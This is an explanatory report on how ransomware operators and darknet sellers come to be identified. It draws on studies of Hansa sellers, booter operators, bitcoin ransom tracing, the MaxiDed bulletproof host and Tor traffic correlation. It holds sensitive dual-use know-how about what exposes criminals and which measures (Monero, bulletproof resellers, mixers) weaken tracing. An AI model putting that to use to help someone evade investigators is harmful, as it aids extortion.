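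There is also a legal argument for the practice. American judges normally exclude evidence that police obtained illegally, but they may admit it if police also found it through a genuinely independent source or would inevitably have found it anyway. Courts have also let the government protect informants' identities. Human Rights Watch objects that an agency which secretly decides one of these exceptions applies has taken over the judge's job, because the defendant never learns there was anything to challenge.

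How far any of this applies to ransomware is unknown. WHYY's *Report alleges police use secret evidence collected by feds to make arrests* notes that this happens especially in drug arrests. Traffic stops are not much use against someone extorting a company from another continent. Intelligence agencies may well know things about ransomware gangs that they would rather not explain in court, but that is a guess. American and German authorities have not said how they identified the alleged leaders of LockBit and REvil, but withholding an explanation is different from giving a false one.

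If parallel construction does happen in these cases, a suspect's careless post would make a convenient cover story, because anyone could have found it and explaining it in court reveals no secret method. But Human Rights Watch lists requests for telephone call records among the tactics agents may use to rediscover evidence, and a cover story based on those would exaggerate the importance of records held by outsiders instead. Parallel construction therefore makes court files less reliable, but it does not always exaggerate carelessness.

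A slip used as a cover story would usually be real. But police who already have a name can search for that person's old accounts until they find a reused nickname, and they might not have been able to find the person from the nickname alone.

### What 1,733 uncaught sellers did

Hansa was a darknet market on the Tor network where people sold mainly drugs for bitcoin. Dutch police took control of it on 20 June 2017 and ran it for a month before closing it, during which they changed the site to store passwords in readable form. *Risky Business?* (Van de Laarschot and van Wegberg, 2021) uses the seized database to measure the security habits of 1,733 sellers. The sample includes people because they had sold something on Hansa, whether or not police ever identified them, so the study gives a rare view of how sellers ordinarily behaved, rather than only those who were caught.

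The researchers excluded users who joined after the takeover, since many had just fled another market that the FBI had closed, and the data would not have shown their earlier experience. They then used a statistical method to sort similar sellers into five groups, based on how long they had been selling, whether they were active elsewhere, and how many physical and digital items they had sold. Novices had made few sales of any kind. Drug Dealers and Drug Lords sold almost nothing but drugs, the Drug Lords in much larger numbers. Digital Fraudsters sold goods such as stolen card details, and a small group of Cybercrime Elites sold far more digital goods than anyone else.

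For each seller the researchers looked for several habits:

- **Passwords.** Police ran a program that estimated how many guesses an attacker would need, and returned only the results. The researchers also checked whether each password appeared among 573 million that had leaked from other sites.
- **Two-factor login.** Hansa let sellers require a second step, in which they decrypted a message with a private key that only they held.
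- **Encryption keys.** Sellers published a key so that customers could write to them privately. The researchers checked how strong it was and whether the same key appeared on other markets, using data from a darknet search engine called Grams.
- **Payouts.** With the tracing service Chainalysis, they checked whether a seller's bitcoin went directly to a mainstream exchange or to a hosted wallet, meaning one that a company runs for its customers. A court can order such companies to reveal who a customer is.

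The basics were in good shape. The median password would have taken about 30 billion guesses, only five sellers had no encryption key, and only nine had a weak one. The other results were much worse:

| Group | Sellers | Password found in leaks | No two-factor login | Same key on another market | Direct payout to mainstream exchange or hosted wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 988 | 20% | 45% | 69% | 5% |
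| Drug Dealers | 509 | 13% | 29% | 71% | 11% |
| Drug Lords | 110 | 12% | 18% | 74% | 21% |
| Digital Fraudsters | 103 | 27% | 56% | 75% | 20% |
| Cybercrime Elites | 23 | 13% | 43% | 71% | 48% |
| All sellers | 1,733 | 17% | 39% | 71% | 10% |

The percentages exclude sellers missing the relevant data. Passwords were available for 1,081 sellers and payout addresses for 1,451. The figures on keys cover the 908 sellers whom the researchers knew to be active on other markets. The paper's text attributes the figure of nearly half in the last column to the Drug Lords, but its counts are 23 of 109 for the Drug Lords and 11 of 23 for the Cybercrime Elites.

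### Slips or trade-offs?

Reusing a key looks like a trade-off. It helps investigators link a seller's accounts, but it also proves to customers on a new market that this is the seller they already trust. If sellers reused keys out of forgetfulness, the Drug Lords should have done so less often, since they were the most likely to use two-factor login and among the least likely to have a leaked password. But they reused keys about as often as everyone else, with no statistically significant difference between the groups.

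The 71% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers recognised those 908 sellers by customer ratings the sellers had imported from elsewhere, and someone who imports ratings has already decided to be recognisable. Among all sellers with a key, the researchers still found the same key on another market for 52%. A prosecutor could truthfully tell a court that a Hansa seller gave himself away by reusing his key, and someone reading the court file would not learn that most of his competitors had done the same.

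Password reuse exposed by leaks is closer to a pure slip, since creating a new password takes almost no effort. But a match doesn't prove that the seller had used the password on another site, because somebody else may have chosen the same one. Two-factor login is a borderline case, since it adds a small nuisance to every login.

Neither precaution does much to hide a person's identity. Both mainly keep thieves and rivals out of the account. They didn't protect sellers from the police who were running Hansa, because even a seller with a strong password had to tell the market where to send his money.

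Sending payouts directly to exchanges is the habit most relevant to ransomware and the hardest to classify. It is quick and convenient, which suggests a deliberate trade-off. But van de Laarschot and van Wegberg suggest that some sellers may have believed bitcoin was completely anonymous. If so, they were unaware of the risk, rather than knowingly accepting it or having a moment of inattention.

It is also odd that Novices did best on this measure, but they may have had fewer payouts. If one traceable payout was enough to put a seller in the last column, a seller with an illustrative 1% chance of making one each time would have a 5% chance after five payouts and a 21% chance after 24. The Drug Lords may have been no more careless per payout than the Novices and simply had many more payouts.

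The overall figure of 10% is a minimum, because Chainalysis could connect only about 14% of the 19,238 payout addresses to any known service. But a traceable payout doesn't always lead to the seller. Some sellers may have used money mules, people who receive and pass on funds for someone else.

The researchers expected people who sell malware and stolen cards to be better at digital security than drug dealers, but found that they were often worse. They suggest that drug sellers saw more danger, since posting a parcel creates physical evidence and at least 35 countries have the death penalty for drug offences. Drug sellers also earned far more and could perhaps afford expert help. Only 3% of buyers, who had less to lose than either group of sellers, used two-factor login. This pattern fits the view that criminals use as much security as they think they need, which makes "careless" the wrong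 word for most of the behaviour the researchers measured.

It also casts doubt on the division between careful and careless operators in the invented example above. Sellers with strong passwords were more likely to use two-factor login, but the correlation was only 0.22, so either habit is a weak predictor of the other. The researchers write that "even the most seasoned cybercriminals have at least one weak spot". Their figures don't quite establish that, because the researchers measured each habit separately. If the four habits in the table were unrelated, roughly one Drug Lord in seven would have had none of them. That share is low mostly because so many reused their keys.

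The study covers only one market between 2015 and 2017, and about $32 million of the $33 million in estimated sales came from physical goods, mostly drugs. Only 126 sellers specialised in digital goods, and even they ran shops, which, unlike extortion, need repeat customers. Sellers may have taken other precautions that left no trace in Hansa's database, and criminals may have become more careful since. The most important limit is that the researchers didn't connect the habits to later arrests. The study therefore shows how common poor practice was, which court files can't, but not how much it raised anyone's chance of getting caught.

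### Sellers on the risks they took

The Hansa database records what sellers did but not why. Munksgaard and Martin (2020), in *How and why vendors sell on cryptomarkets*, interviewed 13 drug sellers in 2017 and 2018. These sellers had no common security routine beyond the tools that every darknet market requires. One was extremely careful about where he connected from, while others chatted with customers every day on instant messaging apps. Most thought the main danger was in handling and posting the drugs, and put their effort there.

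Some sellers described trade-offs plainly. One small seller worried that his pills rattled in their strips and tried sending them loose, but his customers disliked this because loose pills have no markings.

Police visited another seller after seizing several packages, including a quarter of a pound of marijuana. He lay low for a while but changed nothing in the long run. Forgetfulness is an unlikely explanation, because the visit was a clear reminder of the danger. He seems to have considered the danger, though he may have badly misjudged it.

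We can't tell from thirteen volunteers how common these attitudes are. They had answered an appeal that circulated on a darknet news site and through a writer on the subject, so they were probably better informed than most sellers. They also had a reason to present themselves as professionals. But the interviews do show that sellers in the same market can differ greatly in how careful they are, and that some who took few precautions knew the risks.

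### Does boredom make people slip?

Tired or bored people skip steps, and it seems reasonable to expect criminals to do the same. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues (2020) found plenty of boredom, and they argue that running the services cybercrime depends on is tedious administrative work, little different from looking after servers for a legitimate company.

Their evidence comes from eleven interviews with people who ran booters, services that knock websites offline for a fee, and from an archive of more than 70 million posts on criminal forums and chat channels. Booter operators rent servers, fix them when they fail, answer complaints and move everything when a hosting company throws them out. One former operator said that after almost a year he had "lost all motivation, and really didn't care anymore".

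He quit, though he sounds like someone about to make a mistake. Another person got bored with a network of hijacked computers and deleted it. According to the blog Light Blue Touchpaper's summary of the research, people are far more likely to leave cybercrime through burnout than through the justice system. If that is right, boredom may reduce the number of people who get identified, because some quit first. It could also make them sloppy in their last few months. The researchers didn't measure whether bored operators dropped their precautions, so anyone who cites fatigue as a cause of slips is relying on common sense.

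Collier and colleagues found that operators often avoid shutdowns by following rules of thumb they pick up from each other, with little idea of why the rules work. An operator can follow every rule and still be exposed when one stops working. Other operators might call this a slip, but paying closer attention wouldn't have prevented it.

Much of the tedious work also involves dealing with outsiders. Each time a hosting company closes a server, the operator has to open an account with another company, which then has a record of him too. The researchers recommend frequent takedowns because the extra work might bore people into quitting. If the contact explanation is right, takedowns should also give investigators more records to read, even when an operator doesn't quit.

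Booters are a limited guide to ransomware, which can pay far more, because people will presumably put up with much more boredom for a share of a multimillion-dollar ransom. But ransomware gangs, like booter operators, have to maintain servers and provide customer support, including persuading victims that paying will get their files back.

### Have criminals learned from the arrests?

The slip explanation predicts fewer identifications as criminals learn, but the Hansa data is mixed on whether they do. Drug Dealers had been selling longer than Novices and were more likely to use two-factor login, but they were twice as likely to have a traceable payout. The Cybercrime Elites were the most experienced group, yet nearly half of them sent money directly to mainstream exchanges or hosted wallets. Experience seems to have made sellers better at some precautions but not careful in general.

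Police operations in 2024 and 2025 gave ransomware criminals a stronger reason to learn. In May 2024 Europol announced Operation Endgame, an international campaign against the malware, servers and money services that ransomware gangs use. A second round of takedowns followed in May 2025. Police also named suspects publicly and released videos meant to frighten others into giving information.

Recorded Future, a security company that monitors Russian-language forums, reports in *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) that the campaign set off "OPSEC overhauls" there, as well as arguments about whom to trust and whether renting out malware was still viable. Operators moved their conversations to closed channels. Ransomware groups changed their names, spread their communications over decentralised platforms and vetted new affiliates more strictly.

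If criminals made these changes, they were certainly paying attention. But most of the changes protect a gang against undercover police and informers. A closed chat channel doesn't protect a ransom that passes through an exchange. Talking about security on a forum is also easier than practising it, as shown by the seller who went back to his old habits after a police visit.

Nobody seems to have published a count of identifications from before and after, so it is unclear whether they then fell. The names that police have released don't settle the question. German police put one alleged member of the Trickbot gang, whose members developed the Conti ransomware, on their wanted list in the first round of Endgame and announced four more names in the second. Despite this apparent increase, precautions adopted in 2024 could not have prevented identifications based on Conti's internal chats, which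 had leaked in 2022.

Public announcements are also incomplete. Recorded Future found leaked chats that mentioned searches and detentions of Conti members, many of which had not appeared in Russian or English-language media. A fair test would compare criminals who started after May 2024 with those who started earlier, at the same stage of their careers. Arrests can come long after identification, as with Stokes, so many of the relevant cases may not be public yet.

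## What trail does a ransom payment leave?

A ransom paid in bitcoin leaves a public record that nobody can delete, but the record contains no names. Where the money goes next determines whether the record exposes anyone. Payment is a good test of the contact explanation because every extortionist needs to be paid.

### How a public blockchain works

A blockchain is a list of transactions, and thousands of computers each keep a copy. Bitcoin's list goes back to 2009, and anyone can read it. Each entry shows which addresses sent and received money, how much and when. An address is a string of letters and digits that works rather like an account number. Spending the money there requires the address's private key, a secret number that only the owner should have. No company issues addresses, so one person can create thousands without showing identification.

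Early ransomware gangs collected ransoms through prepaid products such as MoneyPak and Paysafecard. Huang, Aliapoulios and colleagues (2018) point out in *Tracking Ransomware End-to-end* that local law could force the companies behind these products to reverse a payment or track its recipient. Bitcoin has no such company or customer files, but it records every payment publicly and permanently. An analyst who learns today who owned an address can therefore look up every payment it received ten years ago.

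### How analysts group addresses

An extortionist may use thousands of addresses, so analysts try to work out which ones share an owner. They look for addresses that fund the same transaction and for change that returns to the payer. There is change because Bitcoin users must spend each amount they receive whole, like a banknote.

Suppose that A is the address in a ransom note and a victim has paid 3 bitcoin into it. Address B holds 2 bitcoin, and nobody knows who owns it. Then the following transaction appears (leaving out the small network fee):

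| Money in | Money out |
|---|---|
| 3 bitcoin from A | 4 bitcoin to C |
| 2 bitcoin from B | 1 bitcoin to A |

Spending from A and B required both private keys, so the analyst infers they have the same owner. The 1 bitcoin that went back to A looks like change, so C received a payment of 4 bitcoin. The analyst can check who else paid into B and may find a second victim who never reported the crime.

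Both inferences can be wrong. In an arrangement called a CoinJoin, strangers combine their payments into one transaction, and each approves only their own part. If A's owner and a stranger who owned B had each paid 2 bitcoin to C, the entry would look the same, and the analyst would wrongly assign B to the extortionist. Because analysts repeat the step, they would also add every address whose money had ever been spent together with B's.

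Change can also mislead an analyst because many wallet programs send it to a new address instead of back to the old one. The entry would then show 4 bitcoin going to C and 1 to the new address, with nothing to mark either as change. An analyst who mistook the 4 bitcoin for change would add C to the extortionist's group, even if C belonged to a shop.

Even a correct grouping of addresses doesn't always identify one person. In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) studied the leaked chats of the Conti gang and found that four members, nicknamed "viper", "jumbo", "ganesh" and "sonar", had addresses that spent money together, probably because the four shared a wallet.

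### What the early studies traced

Locky and Cerber, two widespread ransomware programs of the 2010s, gave each victim a new bitcoin address, so one victim's report revealed little about the others. Huang and colleagues got around this by infecting their own test machines, collecting the ransom addresses and sending 0.001 bitcoin to each. Locky's operators later spent the test payments together with real ransoms. All 28 test payments led to the same group of 7,093 addresses, so any one of them would have been enough to find it. The group also included an address that a real victim had paid, which supported the result.

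Cerber's operators moved each payment to an intermediate address before combining it with others. The researchers had to assume that the same people controlled both addresses, which was reasonable because neither had any other use.

Huang and colleagues traced at least $16 million from 19,750 likely victims over two years. Two of the ten ransomware families took 90% of it, according to their slides, and one family sent 40% of its revenue to BTC-e, a Russian-run exchange that American authorities later seized. The labels showing which addresses belonged to exchanges came from Chainalysis, which employed one of the researchers, and outsiders can't easily check them. *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (2018) covered 35 families between 2013 and mid-2017 but found a minimum of only $12.8 million. Both totals depend heavily on which addresses the researchers started with.

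The operators revealed much of their business, though not their names, just by collecting the ransoms and cashing them out. They hadn't made a careless mistake in any ordinary sense.

Gray and colleagues had a better starting point because the Conti leak contained 666 bitcoin addresses. They read the ten messages before and after each one to work out what it was for, and most turned out to be for salaries. They then followed the money backwards and counted an address as a likely ransom address if it met three conditions:

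- It had sent money, directly or indirectly, to an address in the leak.
- It had split its money by an exact multiple of 5%, as when a gang and an affiliate share a ransom.
- It had received more than 99% of its funds from a low-risk exchange or from one large unidentified group of addresses.

This produced 75 addresses and $83.9 million in likely ransoms to Conti and its predecessor, Ryuk. Adding the payments already known brought the total to $104.4 million, more than 90% of it from the unidentified group and the American exchange Gemini. That share is partly a result of the third condition, since the same two sources supplied about 71% of the confirmed payments alone. The method also misses many addresses, since only 17 of 32 confirmed Conti addresses had split their money this way.

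The salary payments reveal more about how Conti's members could be identified. Wallets in the leak sent $4.3 million to Gemini and $2.9 million to Binance, exchanges that check their customers' identities. Gray and colleagues call this poor operational security, which seems fair for the senior members. But some recruits had never been told what the work was for, and an employee who doesn't know he works for criminals has no reason to hide where his salary goes. Conti's secrecy therefore depended partly on these employees.

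### Following a LockBit ransom

In May 2025 someone hacked LockBit's management panel and published its database. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) reports 25 bitcoin addresses in the leaked negotiation chats, 19 of which had received money. The ransoms totalled only 6.77 bitcoin, so the sample is small, and police had already disrupted the gang.

In 16 of the 19 cases, between 19% and 20% of the money soon went to an address in LockBit's database, and the rest stayed where it was or went to a change address. This matches the 20% that LockBit charges its affiliates. In 11 cases the remainder later left the original address, sometimes about a week afterwards. In seven of those 11, it ended up in one of two collecting addresses, pooled with money from many other sources. (The paper's counts of payment patterns add up to 20 instead of 19, so at least one is slightly off.)

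The two collecting addresses appeared to belong to two different exchanges. Each had received more than 200,000 bitcoin, so the LockBit money was a tiny part of what passed through them. Castaño and colleagues think the money probably went from there to the affiliates. The affiliates may also have already had accounts at the exchanges, since exchanges commonly sweep customers' deposits into one large address. Either way, the public trail stops being useful at that point, because only the exchange's own books show whose balance went up.

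The table shows which records a typical ransom leaves along the way. An exchange's know-your-customer check usually involves an identity document.

| Step | Record | Who holds it | Name on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim buys bitcoin | Customer account and bank transfer | Exchange or negotiation firm; bank | Victim's |
| Victim pays the ransom | Blockchain entry; address in the chat | Everyone; victim and gang | None |
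| Gang takes its share | Blockchain entry; affiliate's login on the panel | Everyone; gang | Nickname |
| Affiliate moves the rest | Blockchain entries; laundering service's logs, if any | Everyone; laundering service | Usually none |
| Affiliate deposits it at an exchange | Blockchain entry; customer account | Everyone; exchange | Account holder's, if the exchange checks |
| Affiliate withdraws ordinary money | Bank transfer | Exchange; bank | Account holder's |

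On the criminal's side, a legal name usually appears only at the cash-out, as it allegedly did with Kai West's payment account. Even then, that name may belong to a money mule. About 26% of the LockBit ransom money went straight to three exchanges, so some ransoms reached the cash-out stage quickly.

### How much money moves, and where

American banks and other financial firms report suspected ransom payments to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) counts 4,194 incidents and more than $2.1 billion in payments over those three years. They peaked at about $1.1 billion in 2023 and fell to $734 million in 2024, after police disrupted BlackCat and LockBit.

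Chainalysis uses blockchain data to estimate how much victims pay in ransom. Its estimate for 2025 is about $820 million, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, and it expects that figure to rise to $900 million as it identifies more payments. The share of victims who paid fell to a record low of 28%.

The two sources give very different figures for the typical ransom in 2024. FinCEN reports a median payment of $155,257, while Chainalysis' *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* gives $12,738. Neither count is complete. FinCEN depends on what financial firms notice and includes attempted payments, while Chainalysis counts only payments it has linked to a gang.

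Chainalysis also raised its total for 2024 from $813 million to $892 million. The payments that made up the additional $79 million had been public since the victims made them, but the company hadn't yet identified them as ransoms. A payment record can therefore exist for a year or more before anyone links it to a crime.

According to FinCEN, gangs overwhelmingly collect ransoms in wallets that no company runs, then launder the money through exchanges. Chainalysis reports that the ten largest ransomware strains of 2025 differed in their laundering channels, which helps investigators tell gangs apart and follow criminals who work with several of them. Always using the same services may not be careless, but it makes a gang's money easier to recognise.

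Professional launderers handle a growing share of criminal cryptocurrency. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) cites a Chainalysis estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in 2025, including $16.1 billion through Chinese-language networks. These figures cover all cryptocurrency crime, and ransoms are only about 1% of the total.

### Does payment always expose someone?

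A gang can avoid leaving a bitcoin trail by asking for a privacy coin such as Monero, which hides the sender, the recipient and the amount. The grouping methods described above don't work on Monero in the same way. Yet FinCEN counted 3,489 reported ransom payments in bitcoin between 2022 and 2024 and only 55 in Monero. Presumably bitcoin is easier for victims to buy and for criminals to sell in large amounts.

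In the leaked LockBit chats, some affiliates offered a discount of around 20% to victims who paid in Monero, or about $100,000 on a $500,000 ransom. Some of the discount may reflect lower laundering costs, but the offer suggests that affiliates knew about bitcoin's public trail and would give up money to avoid it. Using bitcoin is therefore a trade-off under the removal test. The necessary contact is receiving something of value, and Monero doesn't remove that. The victim still has to buy the coins from somebody, and a criminal who wants ordinary money still has to sell them.

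Tolerant exchanges weaken the trail at its most useful point because they can't give police a name they never asked for. Exchanges that do ask may know only the name of a middleman. Gray and colleagues traced $17.9 million in likely and confirmed ransoms to Huobi and $12.6 million to Binance. Both check their customers' identities, but the Russian-linked exchange Suex had used accounts at both to trade for its own customers.

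Tolerance doesn't always last. The United States seized BTC-e and later imposed sanctions on Suex. A criminal who relied on such an exchange has to hope it kept no useful records, and he can't change the information he already gave it.

Mixers and professional launderers also make money harder to follow, but every service a criminal uses is another outsider that may keep logs or cooperate with investigators. He can avoid them all by not spending the money, and some thieves have left stolen coins untouched for years, but most extortionists want to use the money sooner.

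A ransom payment therefore nearly always leaves a record, but the record exposes a person only if investigators can connect it to an account whose holder's identity someone knows. This supports a weaker version of the contact explanation, one that doesn't claim every careful operator eventually gets caught.

### How accurate is address grouping?

The accuracy of these methods became an issue in the American case against Roman Sterlingov. Prosecutors accused him of running Bitcoin Fog, a mixer that, according to Stout, moved more than 1.2 million bitcoin in nearly ten years. They relied on Reactor, Chainalysis's tracing software.

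Fortune (2024) reports that a defence expert from the rival company CipherTrace called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable" and pointed out that no standards body oversees such companies. According to Accounting Today's *Wall Street Backed Crypto Tracer Under Attack Ahead of Trial*, the defence also argued that Chainalysis couldn't state its error rate or cite peer-reviewed research supporting its accuracy. Chainalysis resisted requests for its source code. The missing error rate was a serious objection because judges should receive an estimate of a method's error rate where possible, according to official guidance quoted in Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test*.

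Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) describes several answers the government gave. A Chainalysis witness said that Reactor was more likely to leave addresses out than to include wrong ones. A cooperating defendant had reviewed a set of grouped addresses and found 99.9146% of them correct. Investigators had also made undercover transactions with Bitcoin Fog, and Reactor attributed the addresses correctly.

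The judge admitted the evidence, and the jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024. The judge's ruling means the method was reliable enough for a jury to consider, which is a lower standard than showing that every attribution was right.

An error rate of 0.0854% would mean about six wrong addresses in a group the size of Locky's. That would hardly affect an estimate of a gang's revenue, but it would matter a great deal if one of the six connects the defendant to the crime. Errors also occur together, because one CoinJoin the software misses can add a stranger's whole group of addresses. And one person's review of one set of addresses doesn't show how well the software works on others. The undercover transactions are better evidence of its accuracy, because the investigators knew the right answer in advance.

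If Reactor does tend to leave addresses out, some money may go untraced. For a criminal court, that is a safer error than including a wrong address, which may implicate an innocent person.

Tracing is hard to check independently, partly because tracing companies don't want launderers to learn their methods. In a passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, the court describes a "cat-and-mouse game" between tracing and evasion and considers the risk of giving Sterlingov personal access to the details. The concern is reasonable, but the secrecy means outsiders have to take the company's word. Gray and colleagues, by contrast, published their method and the ransom addresses they derived with it.

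Grouping can show which addresses belonged to Bitcoin Fog, but it can't by itself show who ran the service. Sterlingov's lawyer argued that no evidence connected his client to running it, and even error-free grouping wouldn't have rebutted that argument.

### Taking the money back

Investigators can sometimes recover a ransom without arresting anyone. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American East Coast, paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, to a gang called DarkSide. A month later the Justice Department announced that it had seized 63.7 of them. According to the FBI's affidavit, agents followed the payment on the public blockchain to an address for which the FBI held the private key. The FBI didn't explain in the affidavit how it got the key.

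The seized coins were about 85% of the ransom, which suggests that they were the affiliate's share and that DarkSide's own share was not recovered. The coins were worth only about $2.3 million because Bitcoin's price had fallen since the payment. The Justice Department announced no arrest with the seizure. In January 2022, seven months after the seizure, an American official said that Russia had detained someone responsible for the attack.

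The FBI needed an address and its key to take the coins. It didn't need to know who had controlled them, so the same method would work against an AI system.

Investigators may not need the private key to stop a criminal from spending a ransom paid in stablecoins. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer tries to keep its value equal to that of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. Tether, the company behind the largest one, controls the program that records who holds its tokens. It can add an address to a blocklist, which prevents even someone with the private key from transferring tokens out. This works without anyone knowing the criminal's name, but someone has to identify the address before he empties it. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze an address.

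Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) notes that Tether has frozen addresses linked to scams, terrorist financing and sanctions evasion. These freezes rarely affect a ransom directly, because few ransoms are paid in Tether. FinCEN recorded only one such payment in three years, worth $125,000. Freezes could matter more if a launderer later exchanges the ransom for stablecoins.

There appears to be no public total for ransom money that analysts traced but nobody recovered. FinCEN reports how much victims paid but not how much they got back. In a small example from the LockBit leak, Castaño and colleagues traced the gang's share of 16 ransoms, about 0.67 bitcoin, to addresses that mostly received money without sending any on. Anyone could see the coins there, but only someone with the private keys could move them.

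## What trail do hosting, software and messages leave?

An extortionist also has to rent servers, connect to them and exchange messages. Anyone can see the path of a bitcoin ransom, but the records of hosting companies and internet providers are private. Investigators need a court order, a search or a cooperative company to see those records, and the company may have deleted them by then.

### Who knows who rents a server?

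A gang needs servers to control its malware, store stolen files and host its chat page and leak site. An ordinary hosting company has the customer's account name, payment method and login IP addresses. Police can demand these records with a court order, although requests to another country take longer. The company will also usually shut down a server once it learns what it is used for.

Some criminals therefore use "bulletproof" hosts, which knowingly rent to them and help them stay online despite complaints. According to Intel 471's *A new era of bulletproof hosting providers emerge*, a service called ccweb hosted LockBit and Conti campaigns on a fast-flux network, which keeps changing the internet addresses that lead to a site.

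A bulletproof host can ignore a subpoena, but it still has to know which customer has paid for which server. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) examines the records of one such company, MaxiDed, which was registered in Dominica and openly advertised which kinds of abuse it allowed. Dutch and Thai police shut it down in May 2018 and arrested two men, allegedly its owner and its administrator. The seized database covered more than seven years and contained customers' contact details, orders, payments and support requests, and the internet addresses of the servers they had rented.

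Police had also been tapping MaxiDed's main server for more than two years before the raid. They probably received a copy of every server order placed during that time, and even a careful customer could not have detected the tap.

Some customers told MaxiDed more than they had to. One asked the staff to reinstall a server's operating system because he had been using the server to control hijacked computers and thought this might be causing complaints. He didn't need to give a reason, so giving one was a careless mistake. But customers couldn't avoid placing an order if they wanted a server from MaxiDed.

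It isn't known from the study how many customers had given their real names, because Noroozian and colleagues didn't examine personal details. They had ethical reasons, partly that some customers may have done nothing illegal. Customers could enter any location they liked and, by the end, pay in several cryptocurrencies. If a customer used a false name, the database would connect a server to an account, but investigators would still have to identify the person behind it, perhaps through payments. The seized servers also didn't contain the staff's live chat and Skype conversations with customers.

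### When the host rents from someone else

MaxiDed ran a marketplace where 14 outside merchants offered servers that they rented from legitimate hosting companies, and it took 20% of each sale. It owned no network itself, and its customers didn't know the merchants existed. The customers' servers were hosted at 394 legitimate companies, 15 of which hosted half of the abuse-friendly servers sold.

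This was hard to see from outside. Noroozian and colleagues checked 220 of these servers in WHOIS, the public register of who holds which internet addresses. The register showed that the hosting company had passed the address on to another business in only 24% of cases, and no entry pointed to MaxiDed. Censys' *Hiding in Plain Sight* reports that today's bulletproof hosts also tend to rent through resellers, and that nobody has a definitive list of these hosts because intent is so hard to observe from the internet.

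The layers protected customers less from MaxiDed itself. The legitimate company could see the machine and its traffic but knew only the merchant, while MaxiDed's database linked the machine to the customer's account. Once police had the database, they could trace a machine to an account without going through the layers in between.

The table compares the places where a gang could run a server. In each case, someone outside the gang can keep a record, but some of these people know much less than others.

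| Where the server runs | What the outsider may know | How investigators can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosting company | Customer's account, payments and logins | Court order |
| Bulletproof host | Customer's account and payments, under whatever name he gave | Seizure, wiretap or an informer |
| Legitimate company behind a bulletproof reseller | The machine and its traffic, but only the reseller's name | Court order |
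| Hijacked computer | Connections to the computer, if its owner logs them | The owner's consent |
| The criminal's own premises | The household or business that pays for the connection | Court order to the internet provider |

Customers of bulletproof hosting mostly paid for permission to use servers for abuse. The median physical server on MaxiDed cost $146 a month if it allowed abuse and $95 if it didn't. Customers got little protection against being cut off. They paid in advance, received no refund when a legitimate company closed a server early, and sometimes had to pay MaxiDed an "abuse fee" to get it back. Depending on the risk category, the companies closed 15% to 23% of servers before the rental period ended.

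Customers responded by renting for shorter periods. Those with the riskiest servers typically paid for 31 days at a time, compared with 91 days for servers that allowed no abuse. That is about twelve payments a year instead of four. Short rentals saved them money when a server disappeared, but each renewal or replacement added another entry to MaxiDed's books.

Governments have also sanctioned these companies. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian bulletproof host that they accused of supplying LockBit, and Dutch police seized its servers in Amsterdam. Sanctions make it illegal for many suppliers and banks to deal with the host, which may force it to find new ones. They don't reveal who its customers were, though seized servers can if the host kept readable records on them.

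Criminals who run a server have to deal with a host, but giving the host a real name is a slip or a trade-off, depending on what the host demands. MaxiDed supports the unavoidable-contact explanation because the host's records covered careful and careless customers alike. But police had to penetrate the company first, and an account in its records didn't necessarily reveal the customer's name. MaxiDed is also only one host, and one that police managed to catch. Hosts that keep fewer records are less likely to end up in a study like this.

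### Software that keeps its own records

Ransomware criminals depend on other people's software as well as their own, and some of it sends data to its maker. In the Stokes case, Microsoft had a record of which Windows installation had opened ngrok's sign-up page. The user may not know about such a record, and the maker can give it to police without being asked, if the law allows.

Switching to software that sends nothing to its maker can remove this record instead of moving it to someone else. A particular program's reports are therefore weak evidence that criminals get identified through unavoidable contact, because extortion doesn't require software that reports to its maker.

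An affiliate who rents ransomware has to log in to the core group's management panel to create the program and negotiate with victims. The panel keeps a record of what he does there, as the leaked LockBit database showed. Writing his own ransomware would free him from the panel, but it would take skill and time. Either way, the victim can keep a copy of the malicious program, and investigators can compare it with programs from other attacks.

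### How Tor users can be traced without a mistake

Tor sends each connection through three volunteer-run computers, called relays. The first relay, the guard, can detect the user's internet address, and the last, the exit, can detect which website he is visiting, but neither can detect both.

Encryption hides the content of traffic but not its timing or volume, so someone who can watch both ends of a Tor connection may still be able to match them. This is called traffic correlation. Suppose 40 kilobytes enter Tor from a flat in Berlin at 14:03:07 and a similar amount leaves Tor for a hosting company's website a moment later. One match could be a coincidence, but if the same thing happens with every click for ten minutes, the person in the flat is almost certainly using the website.

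Johnson, Wacek and colleagues estimated in *Users Get Routed* (2013) how long it would take before a Tor user's connection happened to pass through an adversary at both ends. Their simulator chose relays as the Tor software does and ran on archived data about the real network. They based the simulated users' behavior on recordings of ordinary activities such as web browsing, online chat and file sharing, and ran each simulation at least 50,000 times.

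The researchers tested two kinds of adversary. The first ran relays and hoped that users would pick them. Its standard version contributed 100 megabytes per second, about as much as several volunteer organisations already did. The second ran part of the internet, such as a large network that carries traffic between providers. The outcome for this adversary depended heavily on the user's internet provider, so they tried five popular ones, four in Germany and one in Italy.

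| Adversary | Chance that an ordinary web user has at least one exposed connection |
|---|---|
| Relays with 10 megabytes per second | Under 10% in six months |
| Relays with 100 megabytes per second | Over 80% in six months |
| Relays with 200 megabytes per second | 50% in 30 days |
| One large network, user with the safest provider | 44% in three months |
| One large network, user with the least safe provider | 46% in one day; over 98% in three months |

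These users were exposed without making a mistake, because Tor has to choose relays and may eventually choose bad ones. This is close to what the contact explanation predicts for a careful operator. Some of the numbers are alarming.

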